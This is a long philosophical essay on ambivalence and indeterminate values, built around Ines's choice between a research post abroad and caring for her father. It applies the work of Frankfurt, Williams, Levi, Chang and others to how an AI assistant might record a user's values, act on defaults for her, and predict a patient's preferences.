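Harry Frankfurt argued that inner division is bad for people whatever they value. The division he had in mind is *ambivalence*, a conflict within what a person herself stands behind. *Wholeheartedness* is the absence of such a conflict. Someone who wants a steak and also wants to eat less meat may not be ambivalent, because she may be clear about which desire she wants to win. Similarly, Ines would be wholehearted if she dreaded the sickroom but stood fully behind staying. But she stands behind both the post and her father, so she is ambivalent.

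Frankfurt made his case across several works. It runs roughly as follows:

1. An ambivalent person has not taken a side, so she has no settled will on the matter.
2. Whatever she does, she acts against something she stands behind, and so partly defeats herself.
3. A will that works against itself is defective, much as a diseased body is.
4. Everyone wants to have an undivided will.
5. So everyone has a reason, by their own lights, to become wholehearted.

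The fourth step matters most to a Humean constructivist because, if it is true, every standpoint already contains the ideal of wholeheartedness, and nobody has to bring it in from outside. *Taking Ourselves Seriously and Getting It Right* (Frankfurt 2005) starts from the idea that people do not accept themselves just as they are but want their feelings and choices to make sense. Elsewhere Frankfurt makes the stronger claim that it is a necessary truth that "we wholeheartedly desire to be wholehearted" (quoted in *A Note on Wholeheartedness*, a 2010 blog post).

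The blogger finds this puzzling because Augustine, Kierkegaard and Nietzsche all urged people to be wholehearted, which would be pointless if everybody already wanted it. Some people also seem ambivalent about such advice. Frankfurt could answer that people often resist what they want. But wanting something is also different from valuing it. Ines may wish the conflict would go away, as she might wish a headache would, without thinking that an undivided will matters or gives her a reason to care less about her father.

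### Which step each critic rejects

Patricia Marino (2011) rejects the second step in *Ambivalence, valuational inconsistency, and the divided self*. She argues that it is neither irrational nor self-undermining to value things that can't exist together. If two beliefs contradict each other, at least one is false, but Ines can value both her career and her father without being mistaken about either. If she goes, she loses one thing she stands behind and gains another. That isn't self-defeat in the sense of the second demand, because going is the better option on some admissible weightings.

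D. Justin Coates argues against the third step in *In praise of ambivalence* (2023). He denies that ambivalence is in itself a defect of the will, and thinks wholeheartedness can be one. On his view, when a person has good reasons on both sides, a will that responds properly to those reasons will be divided. In one of his cases, which is close to Ines's, someone is torn between developing herself and her obligations to her family.

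Frankfurt compared making up one's mind to checking a sum, where a person may stop once she is confident enough of the answer. Coates points out that boredom would be a bad reason to stop checking. Similarly, Ines shouldn't decide that her career matters more just because she is tired of being torn. Coates's argument doesn't require reasons that are independent of her values, so a Humean constructivist can accept it.

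Hili Razinsky challenges the first step. She defines ambivalence as having two opposing attitudes to the same thing (quoted in Sbaragli's 2019 review of her book, *Ambivalence. A Philosophical Exploration*). Neither attitude is the real one, and they don't merge into a third. LSE's *Mental Conflict*, an essay based on the book, describes Dan, who might judge that his family should leave but not want it to. His ambivalence shows in his actions, words, silences and tone of voice. Razinsky thinks his opposed attitudes can be as rational as wholehearted ones, because they are connected with each other and with the rest of his life. This suggests an answer to Barros, who identified the agent with her coherent set of values. A person may be one agent because her attitudes are connected, even if they don't all agree.

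Simon Feldman and Allan Hazlett accept Frankfurt's distinction between ambivalence and wholeheartedness but reject his ideal of wholeheartedness. *In Defense of Ambivalence* relies on cases where ambivalence contributes to a person's wellbeing. In a later chapter, *Fitting Inconsistency and Reasonable Irresolution*, they argue that it can be appropriate to leave inconsistent desires unresolved. Suppose Ines could take a pill that made her wholehearted about going. She would pack more cheerfully, but she would also stop minding that she was missing a year with her father, and many people in her place would refuse the pill for that reason.

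*Taking Our Selves Too Seriously* proposes a different ideal of integrity, a kind of humility that accepts the self as multiple and precarious. Full wholeheartedness may also be out of reach. *Emotional Self Dissonance* (2026) argues that people experience events through all their projects, relationships and habits together. It also argues that tensions among these are inevitable, and that ordinary emotions often include a sense of these tensions.

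A common criticism of Frankfurt is that someone can look wholehearted because he has repressed half of what he feels. The philosopher David Velleman made this criticism using one of Freud's patients as an example. Davenport (2015) defends Frankfurt in *The Virtues of Ambivalence*, replying that critics of this sort have not attacked the most compelling version of the view, which he finds in Frankfurt's earlier work. His subtitle describes wholeheartedness as a *telos*, or goal. That claim is more plausible but also weaker, since Ines could regard an undivided will as a distant goal and still reasonably be divided at the end of the month.

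### The regret that remains

Bernard Williams (not the Williams who wrote on indeterminacy) argued in *Ethical Consistency* (1965) that moral conflicts are more like conflicts of desire than conflicts of belief. When a person decides against one of two conflicting beliefs, she has no reason to keep it, but a desire she decides against can survive and may return as regret for what she missed. Williams's example was Agamemnon, who killed his daughter so that the Greek fleet could sail for Troy. Agamemnon might believe that he acted for the best and still lie awake at night, and Williams denied that this would be irrational.

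Williams therefore wanted a theory on which the obligation a person fails to meet does not disappear. He rejected the premise that obligations add up, so that someone who ought to do one thing and ought to do another ought to do both. Without that premise, Ines could have an obligation to go and an obligation to stay without having an impossible obligation to do both. On Brink's view, by contrast, she has only an obligation to do one or the other.

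Regret alone probably can't decide between them. If Ines goes, she can regret leaving her father simply because J4, the judgment that standing by those who raised her matters, is still true of her and is included in both of her coherent resolutions. She could regret the loss even if she were certain that going was right. So regret is good evidence that an outweighed value still holds, but weak evidence that the opposing verdict does.

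If she goes, the surviving value still gives her reasons to ring her father every evening, fly home at Easter and perhaps apologise to her sister, who will do more to look after him. An assistant that took her leaving as a sign that she no longer cared about him would miss these reasons.

### What an AI should record

Many assistants keep notes about a user from one conversation to the next. Suppose that in March, Ines cancelled a conference to take her father to hospital, and the AI wrote "Puts family first" in her profile. Attending would have gained her 2 points of career, while going to the hospital gained 4 points of care. Going to the hospital is worth more whenever 4(1 − *w*) is greater than 2*w*, or when the weight on career is below about 0.67. Her whole admissible range is below that, so she would have made the same choice even when she cared most about her career. The AI therefore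 learned nothing new from it about how she weighs her career against her father.

Suppose the AI uses its record to judge two later cases. In one, the laboratory offers the better terms, with a career score of 8.3. In the other, the original terms stand, but her father's illness turns out to be mild.

| What the AI has stored | Better terms | Mild illness |
|---|---|---|
| "Puts family first" | Stay | Stay |
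| A single weight of 0.5 | Go | Go |
| Weights from 0.4 to 0.6 | No verdict | Go |

An AI that relies on the label gets the mild illness wrong, because every admissible weight favours going. Relying on the average works better there, but the AI would then accept the better terms for her even though her values still permit her to stay. Only the range lets the AI reach a verdict in exactly the cases where her values settle the choice.

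A label can also produce its own evidence. If the AI stops showing Ines news of research posts because it has labelled her as someone who "puts family first", she will have fewer chances to choose her career, and her later record will seem to confirm the label. This follows from how such a profile would work, but how often it happens with real assistants would have to be measured, and probably varies between products.

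A better entry would record only what Ines did: "In March, cancelled a conference to take her father to hospital." The AI should infer little from such events about what she values. It should keep its estimate of her weights separate from the record, and let her read and correct both. To leave the conflict open, it also needs a list of the options she has turned down. Without one, an AI that acted on her range of weights could be caught in the money pump, giving up the better terms one week and accepting the worse ones the next.

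The AI can preserve the conflict and still help. It can act freely where all her resolutions agree, for example by reminding her to ring her sister or finding out when the laboratory needs an answer. It should not accept the post or turn it down.

A record that describes Ines as torn can also become a label. If she finds an old conviction that settles the matter and the AI keeps asking whether she is sure, it is holding her to a conflict she no longer has. The entry "torn between career and family" should be dated and open to correction, like any other entry.

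### What an open conflict costs

Lasting conflict can be hard on people. In research published in 1988, the psychologists Robert Emmons and Laura King asked students to list what they typically tried to do and to rate how much these aims conflicted. Students whose aims conflicted more reported worse moods and more physical complaints. They also tended to think more about the conflicting aims and act on them less. These are correlations, and unhappy people may just notice more conflict. Conflicts between everyday aims may also differ from a single deep conflict like Ines's. Even so, thinking instead of acting is a real danger for someone with a month to decide.

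For a Humean constructivist, the strain of an unresolved conflict gives Ines a reason to end it only if she values what she loses to it, such as sleep or peace of mind. Most people do value these things. But much of the strain may come from not having decided, and a decision could relieve that part even if she still valued both sides equally.

Delay carries its own risk, which doesn't affect the two options equally. Suppose Ines asks the laboratory for another fortnight, and there is a 10 per cent chance that it will offer the post to someone else, in which case she will stay. At a weight of 0.4 she loses nothing, because staying was better anyway. At 0.6, going is better by a full point, so a 10 per cent chance of losing the post is an expected loss of 0.1. The extra time may be worth that risk if she is likely to find an answer, but asking for it slightly favours staying.

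If she never replies to the laboratory's offer, it lapses, and she has in effect turned it down. An AI that manages her correspondence can leave her conflicting values unresolved, but if it also leaves the offer unanswered past the deadline, the effect is the same as refusing it.

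## Acting on a default

Suppose Ines lets an AI assistant manage her correspondence. At noon on the last day of the month, the laboratory writes that it needs an answer by six. Ines is at the hospital with her father and has turned off her phone. If the assistant stays silent, the offer lapses, so whatever it does will favour one side of a conflict her values do not settle. It needs a *default*, a way to act for a person who has not chosen.

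An assistant may need a default even when it can reach her. It may have only seconds to book the last seat on a flight. When planning her week, it must decide dozens of times whether a call with the laboratory or one of her father's appointments gets the better slot, and asking her each time would take longer than the choices justify.

### Rules for unsettled values

In *Conflict and Social Agency* (1982), the philosopher Isaac Levi argued that, contrary to what many theorists assume, a rational person need not settle her conflicts before she acts, and her act need not show that she has settled them. In an example of Sartre's, a young man is torn between staying with his mother and joining the Free French. Levi argued that he could join while his values still conflicted, and without thinking this the best choice, all things considered. Levi thought the same standards of rational choice should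 apply to people, groups and automata, including agents that serve others whose interests compete.

*Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy* (Williams 2014) explains that Levi's rule has two stages. The agent first keeps only the options that are best on at least one way of resolving the conflict. If several remain, the agent chooses, roughly, the one with the best worst case. Levi illustrates the second stage with a man who can take a million dollars for certain or a gamble that offers a 10 per cent chance of five million, an 89 per cent chance of one million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. The gamble is better if the first million is worth less than ten times as much to him as the next four, but he has no settled view on this. Levi says the man may take the certain million because its worst outcome is better, without preferring it to the gamble.

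Each of Ines's options has a worst case among her admissible weightings, even though the outcomes aren't random. Suppose the laboratory has also revised its plan for dividing the year, so that she would be at home when her father most needs help. This version, *Split*, scores 4.9 for career and 4.9 for care.

| Option | Value at 0.4 | Value at 0.5 | Value at 0.6 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
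| Go (8, 2) | 4.4 | 5.0 | 5.6 | 4.4 |
| Stay (3, 7) | 5.4 | 5.0 | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| Split (4.9, 4.9) | 4.9 | 4.9 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Visit at weekends (2, 5) | 3.8 | 3.5 | 3.2 | 3.2 |

At every weight, either going or staying is worth at least 5, so Split is never the best option. Levi's first stage excludes both Split and weekend visits. Staying has a better worst case than going, so his second stage selects Stay.

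A weaker rule excludes an option only if a single rival beats it on every admissible weighting. This rule still excludes weekend visits, because staying always beats them, but it allows Split, which beats going at weights below about 0.48 and beats staying at weights above 0.525. An agent that skipped these tests and chose the option with the best worst case would pick Split.

However, rescaling one value's scores can change which option a worst-case rule selects. If Ines doubles every care score, as before, her admissible weights run from 4/7 to 3/4, and the worst case is about 6.3 for Go, 6.1 for Split and 5.75 for Stay. Levi's second stage now selects Go instead of Stay, and the simple worst-case rule selects Go instead of Split. The choices change because a worst-case rule compares one option's value at one weight with another option's value at a different weight, and Ines's standpoint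 provides no common measure for that comparison. Levi's first stage and the weaker rule only compare options at the same weight, so the change of scale doesn't affect them. The assistant can safely use either to shorten the list, but it needs some other way to make the final choice.

### Whether a compromise can be a default

Ines determinately ought not to choose Split, though a sensible friend might suggest it, because she would rank something else first whichever admissible weight she settled on. A compromise between two people can be fair because each has a claim to something, but the two resolutions of Ines's values are not people, and neither has a claim to half the year. Williams, whose own account also requires an option to be best on some way of settling the question, calls this an "anti-compromise stance".

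Split is easier to defend if the assistant doesn't know whether her values are unsettled. Her values may fix a weight that the assistant has failed to find, and Split limits the damage from a mistake. If the weight is 0.4, going is 1 point worse than the best option and Split is 0.5 points worse. If it is 0.6, staying is 1 point worse and Split is 0.7 points worse.

Split still does slightly worse on average. Whatever probabilities the assistant gives to the different weights, an option's expected value is its value at the average weight, where either going or staying always beats Split. So Split makes sense only for someone who is especially keen to avoid large mistakes. Many people probably want that caution from anyone who acts for them. If Ines does, the assistant has a reason from her own standpoint to choose Split, but otherwise the caution comes from the assistant's designers.

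A lottery can also beat Split. Suppose the assistant gives going a 40 per cent chance and staying a 60 per cent chance. The expected value is 0.4(2 + 6*w*) + 0.6(7 − 4*w*), which equals 5 at every weight. If lotteries count as options, even the weaker rule excludes Split. But Ines would spend the whole year in one place, and in the worst case that year would be worth only 4.4.

Williams distinguishes choosing at random from choosing to randomise. Someone who picks one of two equally good cupcakes at random has still chosen a cupcake, whereas someone who flips a coin has chosen to follow the result. For indeterminate questions, he develops a rule for choosing at random, in which the chance of picking an option matches the share of sharpenings that favour it. For Ines, that share again depends on the scale. The distinction may also matter less when an assistant picks for her. Ines could come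 to stand behind a choice she had made at random, but if her assistant picks at random, she is in much the same position as if it had flipped a coin.

Lotteries are useful in practice to a company whose assistant acts for millions of people, because they stop the assistant from pushing every user whose values are evenly divided toward the same choice. Each user should still know that chance decided her case.

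### Who could criticise the assistant

Williams proposes that a choice is permissible unless it is determinately impermissible. Like Levi's first stage, this rule allows Ines to go or stay, but not to choose Split or weekend visits. His reason for the rule is that only someone who takes sides could say that she chose wrongly.

This protects the assistant only in part. If it accepts the post, Ines's sister could object that the assistant shouldn't have been the one to decide, even if she takes no side between going and staying. She could also object that it didn't try to ring the ward. Williams's defence doesn't answer these complaints, because they concern how the assistant came to choose.

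Acting for someone else also leaves out the judgment that, on Williams's account, a person makes when she settles an indeterminate question herself. The assistant can accept the post in Ines's name, but it can't make that judgment for her. When she turns on her phone, she may decide to stay, and her view would then have an authority that her sister's view lacks.

Williams treats arbitrary judgment as a defect in the agent, even when the act is permissible. He compares such an agent to an unreliable coffee machine that sometimes makes great coffee. A good agent therefore avoids arbitrary judgments when it can. In his example, someone has promised to bring a bowerbird something blue and can bring either a blue plastic spoon or a fork that is somewhere between green and blue. The rule permits both, but she should bring the spoon because only then can she be sure of keeping her promise. Likewise,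 the assistant should first try ringing the ward or asking the laboratory for another day, and should choose between going and staying only if both attempts fail.

### Keeping things as they are, or keeping them reversible

Leaving things as they are can give a person an option her values rule out, even though it sounds neutral. Ines currently has her old job and visits her father at weekends, and staying is better than that at every admissible weight. If the assistant treats the status quo as its default and nobody looks at the matter again, she will keep the worse arrangement.

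A better default may be the act that is easiest to undo. If the assistant refuses the post, Ines probably can't get it back. If it accepts, she can withdraw, though this may inconvenience the laboratory and damage her reputation. Suppose that withdrawing would cost her 0.1 points, and that she later settles on a weight and acts on it:

| What the assistant does | If she settles on 0.4 | If she settles on 0.6 |
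|---|---|---|
| Accepts, and she can withdraw | 5.3 (she withdraws and stays) | 5.6 (she goes) |
| Refuses, and she can't get the post back | 5.4 (she stays) | 4.6 (she stays) |

She loses at most 0.1 points by accepting, but may lose a full point by refusing. This argument for accepting doesn't depend on how much career matters compared with care. If acceptance were binding and the laboratory kept its offer open after a refusal, the same reasoning would favour refusing.

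The argument does depend on how hard it is to withdraw. Someone who felt bound by a promise made in her name might find it very hard. The assistant can make it easier by telling the laboratory that the acceptance is provisional and that Ines has not yet confirmed it. The assistant also needs her permission to accept things for her, and if it has time to wait, it should neither accept nor refuse.

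For small, frequent choices, consistency matters more than reversibility. Suppose that on Monday the assistant moves Ines's call with the laboratory, giving up 10 small units of career for 8 of care, which is an improvement only if the weight on career is below about 0.44. On Thursday it moves her visit to her father, giving up 9 units of care for 7 of career, which is an improvement only if the weight is above about 0.56. Each choice is best on some admissible weighting, but together they leave her with 3 fewer units of career and 1 fewer of care. Williams warns of the same danger when a person settles an indeterminate question one way and later the opposite way. The assistant can avoid it by using a single admissible weight for all the small choices. Any weight in her range will do, provided she can see and change it.

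### Predicting what a patient would have chosen

Doctors and families often have to act for someone who can't say what they want. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) describes S, a 26-year-old woman in a persistent vegetative state after a cardiac arrest. She left no instructions, and her husband and parents disagree about whether she would want artificial feeding to continue.

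A common standard for such cases is *substituted judgment*, under which others should choose as the patient would have chosen. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides the standard into a factual question, what the patient would have decided, and an ethical claim, that others should act on the answer. According to Earp and colleagues, when it is medically unclear which treatment is best, relatives identify the patient's preference only slightly more often than they would by chance.

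Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed an algorithm that would predict a patient's wishes from those of similar people. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* explains that the algorithm would use a large survey to link treatment preferences to characteristics such as age, education and religious affiliation. Critics reply that decisions should reflect the patient's own values rather than broad correlations, and *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* endorses this objection.

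A Humean constructivist would agree that other people's choices can't make it true that S has a reason to refuse treatment, but they can be evidence about whether she has one. Suppose 80 per cent of people like S would refuse feeding. If her values settle the question but nobody knows how, that figure makes it more likely that she would refuse too. But if her values leave the question open, the figure has no bearing on which choice she has more reason to make. Likewise, a default that copies what most people in Ines's position do is evidence about what she has more reason to do only if her values settle the question.

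#### Personalised predictors

Earp and colleagues propose training a language model on a patient's emails, health records and questionnaire answers. The model would predict which treatment she would want, how she would want others to decide, and how certain she is about both. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026) answers their critics and reports early results from other teams. A prototype that used a different kind of machine learning reached an accuracy of up to 70.6 per cent, at least as high as typical estimates of relatives' accuracy. Another team interviewed 1,052 people and built a simulation of each. The simulations matched people's survey answers about 85 per cent as well as the people matched their own answers two weeks later.

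These results are encouraging, but they don't show how a predictor would handle someone whose values are unsettled. Researchers usually test predictors on people who can still decide for themselves, by asking them about imagined illnesses. If someone has no settled view but answers anyway, researchers still treat her answer as the correct one. The 85 per cent figure also adjusts for people's inconsistency. If people repeated their own answers 80 per cent of the time, a simulation that matched 68 per cent of their answers would score 85 per cent. That is a reasonable way to judge a predictor, but it discounts inconsistency that might show a person hasn't settled a question.

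Schwan, one of the critics, asked whether a predictor should aim at the choice the patient would make or the choice that best fits her values. Earp and colleagues prefer the second. They argue that if a patient refused drip medication only because of a morbid fear of needles, doctors shouldn't withhold the medication once she can no longer decide. But a patient like Ines may have no single choice that best fits her values, even if she would make a particular choice when pressed. A predictor of values should then report that it found no answer, whereas a predictor of choices could always produce an answer that hides the conflict.

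The standard itself may be partly to blame. *What the patient would have decided* argues that substituted judgment is indeterminate in content because it does not specify how competent a surrogate should imagine the patient to be. Two relatives could agree about everything S valued and still disagree about what she would have decided, because one imagines her frightened and the other imagines her calm and well informed.

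Language models can also sound confident about predictions that have little evidence behind them. Earp and colleagues suggest that a predictor should show its uncertainty, partly to give a more realistic picture of patients who were unsure themselves. That would help. But as with simulations of Ines, a 50 per cent prediction could mean that S was torn or just that the model had too few of her emails. Critics also worry that families will find it hard to resist a numerical answer. In their 2026 reply, Earp and colleagues say the tool should be optional and people should remain responsible for the decision.

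#### Asking in advance

Patients can have firm views about how others should decide for them even when they are unsure about treatment, but these views may change as they learn more. In one study that Earp and colleagues cite, only 21.8 per cent of patients still gave priority to involving their families after learning that relatives often don't know what a patient wants. The commentators Ballantyne and Style suggested using a predictor to draft instructions that people could correct while they were still able to.

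Ines's assistant could similarly ask her, a few weeks before the deadline, "If I can't reach you on the last day, should I accept provisionally, ask your sister, or let the offer lapse?" She might answer easily, even though she can't say whether she ought to go. Her answer would give the assistant a default that comes from her own standpoint, so it wouldn't have to rely on Levi's rule, a lottery or the choices of similar people. If she never answers, the assistant still needs one of those.

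### How strongly defaults shape choices

A provisional choice is reversible in practice only to the extent that people are willing to reverse it. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 comparisons between opt-out and opt-in choices, with 73,675 participants in all. On average, making an option the default increased its uptake by 0.68 standard deviations, and by 27 percentage points in yes-or-no choices. But the results varied greatly: 46 comparisons found a clear increase, ten found no clear effect and two found a decrease. *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge* estimated the effect at 0.58 from 14 results, with a wide margin of error (0.17 to 1.00).

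Averages like these may be too high if researchers tend to publish only their successes. Jachimowicz and colleagues checked for this and found that, if anything, studies with larger effects were missing. They warn, though, that one of their tests is unreliable when results vary this much.

Research on *nudges*, changes in how a choice is presented that leave people free to choose, gives more reason for doubt. Mertens and colleagues (2022) estimated an average effect size of 0.43. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) corrected the same data for publication bias and reduced the estimate to 0.04. A copy of the data on R-universe puts defaults in the category "structure", along with other ways of arranging options. For that category, the correction reduced the estimate from 0.58 to 0.12, or to 0.23 when Maier and colleagues used only the most precise result from each study. They describe the evidence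 for the category as undecided. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022) reached a similar view of nudges in general in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*.

Some effects can be far from zero even when the average is near zero. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) reanalyses the same data and puts the average of the positive results at 0.37 after correction. It also estimates that about 72 per cent of the statistically significant positive results would be significant again in an exact repetition. Maier and colleagues also found that effects varied in most areas and accept that some nudges may work. Defaults therefore probably have large effects sometimes, but the average is a poor guide to how a default would affect Ines.

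The time people have to decide may explain some of the variation. *The Limits of Defaults* (White et al., 2021) reports that being the default gave an option a strong advantage when people had to decide quickly, but little or none when they had longer.

These studies concern defaults that people set, mostly in forms and menus. An AI assistant's default could have a stronger effect, because the assistant has already acted and Ines may take that as advice. Jachimowicz and colleagues found larger effects when people saw a default as a recommendation or as the status quo. After a provisional acceptance, Ines could easily see the default as both.

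### Telling her, and letting her undo it

When Ines turns on her phone, the assistant should tell her that it accepted because she can undo an acceptance, that it has no evidence her values favour going, and how long she has to withdraw. If it wrote "I accepted because I thought you would want to go", it would present its own choice as hers. Guidance on decisions for disabled people recommends acting on the "best interpretation" of a person's will and preferences when nobody can determine what she wants. *Best Interests in the Mental Capacity Act* raises a similar objection to this guidance, that it permits a hidden exercise of power.

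In *Comparing transparent and covert nudges*, Bruns, Fillon and colleagues (2025) combined 117 results from 23 publications, 88 per cent of them about defaults. They found that telling people about a nudge did not weaken its effect on behaviour and, if anything, strengthened it. This is evidence against the worry that defaults work only if nobody notices them. However, the increase disappeared when they kept only the few studies that included a group without a nudge, and all but two of the studies took place in a laboratory or online.

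This is good news for anyone who wants to use defaults openly, but it also means that an honest message may not protect Ines from the default's influence. Suppose 200 people have evenly balanced values, and the assistant provisionally accepts for 100 of them and provisionally refuses for the other 100, with everyone free to reverse its decision. If the average 27-point effect applied to them and was equally strong in both directions, about 63.5 per cent of the first group would go, compared with 36.5 per cent of the second. The true difference could be much smaller or larger, but any difference would come from the assistant's choice rather than their values.

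The assistant can reduce this influence by asking Ines, "Do you want to go or stay?", with neither answer filled in. It should give her several days to reply, since defaults seem to matter less when people have time. It should also ask well before withdrawing becomes disruptive, because the laboratory will soon turn other candidates away and her sister may start arranging care. If Ines never replies, the assistant's six o'clock acceptance stands, and she will go abroad because of it.

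## Letting the person's later choice settle the matter

When Ines turns on her phone, she can confirm the assistant's provisional acceptance or withdraw it. Suppose she thinks about it for several days and confirms. Her assistant, the laboratory and her sister will probably all treat the matter as settled. But going and staying were both open to her before she chose, and it isn't obvious how choosing one could give her more reason to do it.

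In *Existentialism Is a Humanism* (1946), Sartre describes a young man torn between staying with his mother and joining the Free French. His brother had died in the German offensive of 1940, and his mother now lived only for him. Sartre recalls telling him that he was free and should choose. Sartre thought the young man couldn't settle the question by asking how much he loved his mother, because only staying with her could show that he loved her enough to stay.

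Chang's *Hard Choices* (2017) takes Sartre to mean that no reasons or values exist before a person chooses. Chang calls choosing in such a situation *plumping*, in contrast with *picking*, where someone knows that two options are equally good and takes either. A Humean constructivist doesn't have to follow Sartre this far. The young man already values both his mother and the fight, so he has a reason to stay and a reason to go. But before he chooses, there is no fact about which reason is weightier, and his choice may or may not create one.

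### What a choice might change

On the simplest account, choosing changes what a person values. Suppose that when Ines decides to go, she comes to judge that her career matters more than her father's care when the two are this closely balanced. That judgment rules out every weight on career up to 0.5, and going is better at all the weights that remain. She now ought to go, though this wasn't true when she was choosing. Nothing else in her standpoint supports the new judgment, but that doesn't disqualify it, since the two convictions about trade-offs that gave her a range from 0.4 to 0.6 may have had no further support either.

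This account also allows a mistake to create reasons. Greif imagines someone who mistakenly discards one correct judgment, then another, and ends up with quite different reasons. He objects that what is right for her now depends on what she got wrong. Suppose Ines's standpoint had fixed the weight at 0.58 all along, but she overlooked this, decided to stay and came to care more about her father as a result. By her new values, she ought to stay. A constructivist can accept that and add that, on the day she chose, she ought to have gone. That seems tolerable, but it means her choice could replace an answer her standpoint already gave as easily as it could supply a missing one.

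Another problem is that people can't just decide what to value, any more than they can decide what to believe. Chang (2013), in *Commitments, Reasons, and the Will*, points out that nobody could believe that 2 + 2 = 5 just by deciding to, even for a million dollars. Ines can decide to go, but if she sees no reason to favor either her career or her father, she may not be able to make herself judge that her career matters more.

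#### Chang on commitment

Chang's own view avoids this problem because a person can decide to commit. Suppose Harry needs a kidney. If he is just the barista who makes your coffee, you have no special reason to give him one of yours, but you may have such a reason if you have committed yourself to him. Chang asks what attitude could explain the difference. Beliefs and desires can't, because people can't adopt them at will. You can choose to endorse your desire to help Harry, but that endorsement is directed at your own state of mind, while your commitment is to Harry. Intentions can't explain the difference either, because intending to cut off your thumb at noon doesn't give you a reason to do it.

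Chang concludes that to commit is to *will* something to be a reason, and that under the right conditions, willing it makes it one. In *Do We Have Normative Powers?*, Chang argues that social norms, moral principles and human interests can't adequately explain this power. In *What is it to be a Rational Agent?* (2021), Chang explores the idea that creating reasons is a central activity of a rational agent, whereas the usual view includes only recognising and responding to reasons.

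*Hard Choices* limits this power to cases where a person's other reasons are on a par, so nobody can will herself a good reason to commit murder. Unlike a promise, a commitment can be made without anyone else knowing, and she can undo it "even in the next moment" if she finds she can no longer stand behind it. But what she does in the meantime may create separate obligations. If she marries, for example, she may later owe alimony.

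A Humean constructivist can't accept all of this. On Chang's view, the reasons that limit the will come from normative facts or from what would satisfy a person's desires, but for the Humean, only the rest of Ines's standpoint can limit what she commits herself to. Chang also describes a power people have when their options are on a par, but Ines's options may be indeterminate instead.

#### Bratman on policies

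Michael Bratman's theory of planning suits a constructivist better. People can adopt policies, such as refusing a second drink whenever they have to drive home, and some policies concern how much weight to give things when they deliberate. Bratman counts such a policy as a form of valuing. Ines could adopt the policy "When my research and my father's care are this closely balanced, my research comes first." She can adopt it by deciding to, so the worry that nobody can decide what to value does not apply to it.

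Chang objects that a policy is only a general intention, and intentions don't create reasons. But her thumb example is persuasive partly because cutting off a thumb conflicts with nearly everything people value. A policy of doing that would fail scrutiny from the standpoint of almost anyone's other values, while Ines's policy conflicts with nothing that could overrule it. A constructivist would have to admit that a person whose values didn't count against losing a thumb could give herself a reason to cut it off. Anyone who accepts what Street says about Ann and her blades of grass has already accepted something similar.

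Bratman points out that intentions can also change a person's reasons indirectly, because people act on them. If Ines moves abroad and then comes home in the middle of the year, she may have no job in either place. Suppose the home option would then score 0 for career instead of 3. The two options would be equal at a weight of about 0.38, which is below her whole range, so she ought to remain abroad. Her move has made one option much worse, without changing her values or committing her to anything.

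#### Williams on making up one's mind

Williams claims less for the choice. By going, Ines judges that her career has enough weight, but Williams calls such a judgment "groundless and arbitrary", and on this account it is still indeterminate whether she ought to go.

The judgment still affects what she may do next. Williams imagines a scoreboard that lists every way to settle the question, which for Ines means every admissible weight. When she goes, she crosses off the weights that favour staying, and her later choices must be best on some remaining weight. On one of his interpretations, the scoreboard is only bookkeeping that keeps her actions consistent while she remains as uncertain as before. On the other, she has formed a new belief. On both, she crosses nothing off if she flips a coin, because a person who flips a coin is trying to stay neutral.

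| Account | What Ines's choice changes | Whether "she ought to go" becomes true | Whether she may change her mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| New value or policy | Her standpoint | Yes, from then on | Yes, if her values or policies change again |
| Chang's commitment | Her reasons, through her will | Yes, while she remains committed | Yes, at any time |
| Williams's judgment | The weights she may still act on | No, it stays indeterminate | Not if her choices together fit no single weight |

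A puzzle from the philosopher Adam Elga shows why the difference matters to someone who is waiting for a choice. Suppose the laboratory gives Ines another day and adds a gift worth 0.1 points whatever she decides. Waiting seems clearly sensible, but if her assistant expects her to go or stay at random tomorrow, with equal chances, waiting comes out best only at weights between 0.48 and 0.52. At a weight of 0.4, waiting is worth 5.0, less than the 5.4 she would get by staying now. At 0.6, it is worth 5.2, less than the 5.6 for going now.

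Williams replies that each way of settling the question should assume Ines will do what it recommends. Waiting is then worth 5.5 at a weight of 0.4 and 5.7 at 0.6, and is the best option at every weight. An assistant therefore has a reason to wait if it expects her to make up her mind, but a reason to act before she can choose if it treats her future choice as a coin toss.

### Whether an earlier choice binds a later one

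The main argument for binding oneself is that people who don't can end up worse off. Ines did in the money pump, when she swapped the improved terms for staying and then swapped staying for the original terms. In 2005, Chang used a sequence with the same structure to argue that a person's other choices must limit which of two options on a par she may choose. On Williams's account, the limit comes from the scoreboard. Staying is better than the improved terms only at weights below about 0.485, and going on the original terms is better than staying only at weights above 0.5. No weight justifies both swaps, so the sequence is determinately wrong even though each swap would be permissible by itself.

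But this argument shows only that Ines should refuse anything worse than what she has already turned down, which is a weaker rule than Williams's. The rules differ if, after she has decided to stay, the laboratory unexpectedly repeats the *improved* offer. The weaker rule allows her to accept, and she ends up where she began, having lost nothing. Williams's rule requires her to refuse, because she has crossed off every weight above 0.485. So the threat of exploitation can't justify the extra restriction.

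Sarah Moss rejects the restriction altogether. In *Time-Slice Epistemology and Action under Indeterminacy* (2015), she argues against Williams that what is rational for a person at a given time depends only on her state of mind at that time. An earlier choice can matter only through what the person now remembers, believes or wants. Suppose Ines has a twin whose memories and values are exactly like hers today. Ines decided last week to stay, but her twin only seems to remember doing so. If the earlier decision bound Ines directly, she would have to refuse the improved offer and her twin could accept it, even though neither could tell which of them she was.

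A Humean constructivist has good reason to side with Moss. If a person's present standpoint and the facts determine her reasons, a past choice can bind her only through something she still values or through facts it has changed. If Ines adopted a policy last week and still holds it, the policy binds her now. If she has dropped it, it binds her only if she values sticking to her decisions or dislikes losing out by changing her mind. Most people probably care about both to some extent, and so have some reason to be consistent. That reason can be outweighed, whereas Williams's rule makes an inconsistent sequence determinately impermissible.

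### Changing a value and going against it

If Ines can drop a policy whenever she likes, it is unclear how she could ever violate one. Suppose she goes abroad with the policy that her research comes first, and in March she misses a deadline so that she can spend a week with her father. She may have gone against her policy, or she may no longer have it.

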